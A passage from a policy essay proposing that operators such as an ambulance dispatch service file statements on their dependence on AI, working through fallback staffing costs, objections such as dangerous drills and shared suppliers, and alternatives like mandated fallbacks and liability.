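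| Staff able to work without the AI | 48 have passed an AI-free shift in the past year; round-the-clock cover needs 45 |
| Time to restore normal service for all calls | 20 hours with these staff, 500 hours without them |
| Loss per hour until then | $100,000, including a price for harm to callers |
| Cost of full reversal | $10 million with these staff, $70 million without them |
| Cost of a supplier switch | $3 million over five months, with the old model still running |
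| Chance of having to reverse | 3 in 10 |
| Cost of the fallback | $10 million, held in a restricted account |
| How the service would notice a fault | Dispatchers decide 200 past calls again each week and compare their choices with the AI's |
| Who else relies on the AI | Two hospitals use its arrival times to call in surgeons |
| Outside help assumed | The next county's dispatch centre |
| Last test | Friday 16 March 2029, 6–10 p.m.; 42 of 50 life-threatening calls (84%) got an ambulance within three minutes; forecast at least 90% |
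| Consequence | No dismissals before the service passes a repeat test, due by 15 June 2029 |
| Point at which the fallback can no longer be restored | June 2031, when the last two people qualified to train dispatchers retire |

With the dispatchers, the shutdown cost is $2 million (twenty hours at $100,000 an hour), and rebuilding, recertifying and retraining add $8 million. Without them, the shutdown cost is $50 million and the other costs are $20 million. The total of $70 million is well above the $43 million at which the fallback becomes worth its price, so the service's own figures are a reason to keep the dispatchers.

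The failed test casts some doubt on the $10 million figure, because the dispatchers may be less capable than the service assumed. But a team that meets the three-minute limit for 90% of calls in the long run would still do this badly by chance in about one test in eight, so a repeat test is a better first response than a fine. The target may also be too strict. In Norway, where people make these decisions, *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* found a median of about two minutes between answering an acute call and sending an ambulance, so half took longer. The service should measure its dispatchers' performance before the AI arrives, or it may fail them for missing a standard they didn't meet even then.

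The last row is probably the hardest to fill in, because a fallback can stop working even if the staff remain. Healthcare Innovation's *Coping With a Prolonged EHR Downtime* describes a hospital laboratory that had been electronic since the 1980s. The laboratory now does far more work than it ever did on paper, and people have forgotten how to manage without computers. Similarly, if the ambulance service's calls doubled, 48 dispatchers would be too few to serve as a fallback, however well trained they were.

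### Objections

*AI changes faster than anyone can write statements.* A supplier may replace its model several times a year, but most of the form describes the service, and a new model doesn't change how many dispatchers can work without AI. A page of figures is also quick to update. The objection is stronger against long forecasts, so a statement is useful mainly for the next year or two. That is usually long enough to decide whether to dismiss staff.

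*Operators will understate their dependence.* They have strong reasons to, and testing only partly prevents it. The March test checks how well the existing dispatchers perform, but the service could test the $70 million estimate for reversing the deployment without them only by dismissing them first. Whether the fallback is worth paying for depends on that figure. A reviewer can check its parts, such as how long new dispatchers take to train, and compare it with other services' estimates, but an estimate built from such parts can still be far too low, as it was for nuclear plants. The objection therefore still holds, and the reviewer should be suspicious of a figure just below the threshold.

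*Publication helps attackers and rivals.* An attacker could exploit the fact that a city has 48 fallback dispatchers and needs 45. A supplier that knew leaving would cost the service $3 million could raise its price by nearly that much without losing the contract. The service could publish the functions, the recovery times and the test results, and give the staffing figures and the cost of switching suppliers only to the reviewer. Callers could still learn whether the fallback works. An army may have reason to hide even a failed test, so its statement would have to go to a legislative committee or an inspector with clearance. The objection rules out full publication for military systems, but it isn't a reason to drop the duty to write the statement.

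*The requirement could delay a better AI.* If an AI finds heart attacks that dispatchers miss, people could die during every month of paperwork. A regulator could avoid this by letting the service install the AI at once and requiring the statement only before the service gives up its fallback. Waiting would then delay only the savings on salaries. Those savings still matter, since $10 million could buy ambulances. If a poor hospital can't afford both an AI and the staff to replace it, a regulator might reasonably accept the dependence.

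Some AI will also do work that people cannot do. During the Iberian blackout, Spanish operators had to manually switch on the equipment that lowers grid voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, found that about 58% of this equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32 and that there was no time to connect the rest. The grid failed within a minute or two. The fallback for a task like that has to be conventional automation, and a rule requiring human operators would make the grid less safe.

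*Dependence comes from many small adoptions.* Switching off all of an operator's AI at once tests its dependence on tools it bought one by one, but misses dependence shared between operators. If an ambulance service's statement relies on help from the next county's dispatch centre, and that centre uses the same model, the help will be unavailable when it is most needed. A regulator could require services that name the same centre as backup to switch off their AI together in a drill, but it could still miss a shared component deep inside products from different suppliers. A form that each operator fills in separately probably cannot solve this problem.

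*Drills are themselves dangerous.* Lifeboat drills are the worst example. The British Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001) reported that over ten years, lifeboat drills and tests killed 12 seafarers and injured 87, while all other accidents on merchant ships killed 73. The Branch had no successful evacuation by lifeboat in its records, though it knew of some on foreign ships. It had also heard that some crews no longer thought the drills were safe, which would leave them without the skills they need in an emergency.

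The industry responded partly by changing lifeboat drills. IIMS's *Lifeboat Incidents* describes amendments to the international rules in 2006 and 2008 that aimed to make them safer. According to Lloyd's List's *Crew do not need to be on lifeboats during drills*, crews no longer have to be in the boat during a launch drill, but some still are because parts of the industry don't know they don't have to be.

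An ambulance service could similarly practise on recorded calls first, then run a live test with the AI ready to take over. E&E News' *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* describes an exercise on Plum Island, off Long Island, where grid engineers could disconnect a live network from the main grid and test it hard without endangering the public. But a safer drill can be less realistic, so any useful test will still carry some risk. South Australia's tests missed the fault because they used a gentler procedure.

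That risk looks bearable in the example. At $100,000 an hour, a four-hour test would cost at most $400,000. Keeping the dispatchers is worth $8 million more than dismissing them, which would cover twenty such tests. For a service where an hour without AI would kill several people, live tests could easily do more harm than good, and most testing would have to use recorded cases.

### Alternatives to a statement

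A government could require a fallback instead of a disclosure. Britain already requires phone companies to take all necessary measures to keep emergency calls available, and Ofcom (2025) fined Vonage £700,000 because some of its business customers could not make such calls during a fault in late 2023. For emergency dispatch, requiring a fallback seems better than a duty that lets the operator report a dangerous dependence and continue operating with it.

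But BT was also under a legal duty to prepare for outages when its backup failed, and its lack of preparation became clear only after 14,000 calls had failed. Under a direct duty, the regulator would still need the test, the staffing figures and the recovery times, which make up most of the statement. Outside the most urgent services, a uniform duty could also waste money by forcing operators to keep fallbacks that cost more than they are worth, whereas a statement lets the reviewer judge which fallbacks are worth keeping.

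Limits on concentration would address the problem that statements handle worst, which is many operators depending on the same model. A regulator could, for example, allow no more than a third of a region's dispatch centres to use the same model. If that model failed, neighbouring centres that used a different one could help. However, some centres would have to use a worse model, and different models may still share a flaw. Such limits would also preserve only the ability to switch suppliers and would not maintain human dispatchers' skills.

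Liability would make operators pay for the harm they cause instead of requiring them to fill in forms. But the harm may come from the shutdown itself. If the ambulance service had to compensate everyone who waited longer after it switched off a faulty AI, its managers would have one more reason to leave the AI running. The law would instead have to penalise the service for lacking a fallback, and a court would then need to know what fallback it should have had. Operators may also be unable to pay, as has happened with orphaned oil wells.

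The case for requiring nothing is strongest where dependence is shallow. The US Treasury removed Claude in about a week without any dependence statement, and the Pentagon switched suppliers in about seven months. Most AI tools in most offices are probably like the Treasury's, so the trigger should exempt them. An ambulance service that has dismissed its dispatchers is different, because there may be nobody left to train replacements by the time it finds out what it has lost.
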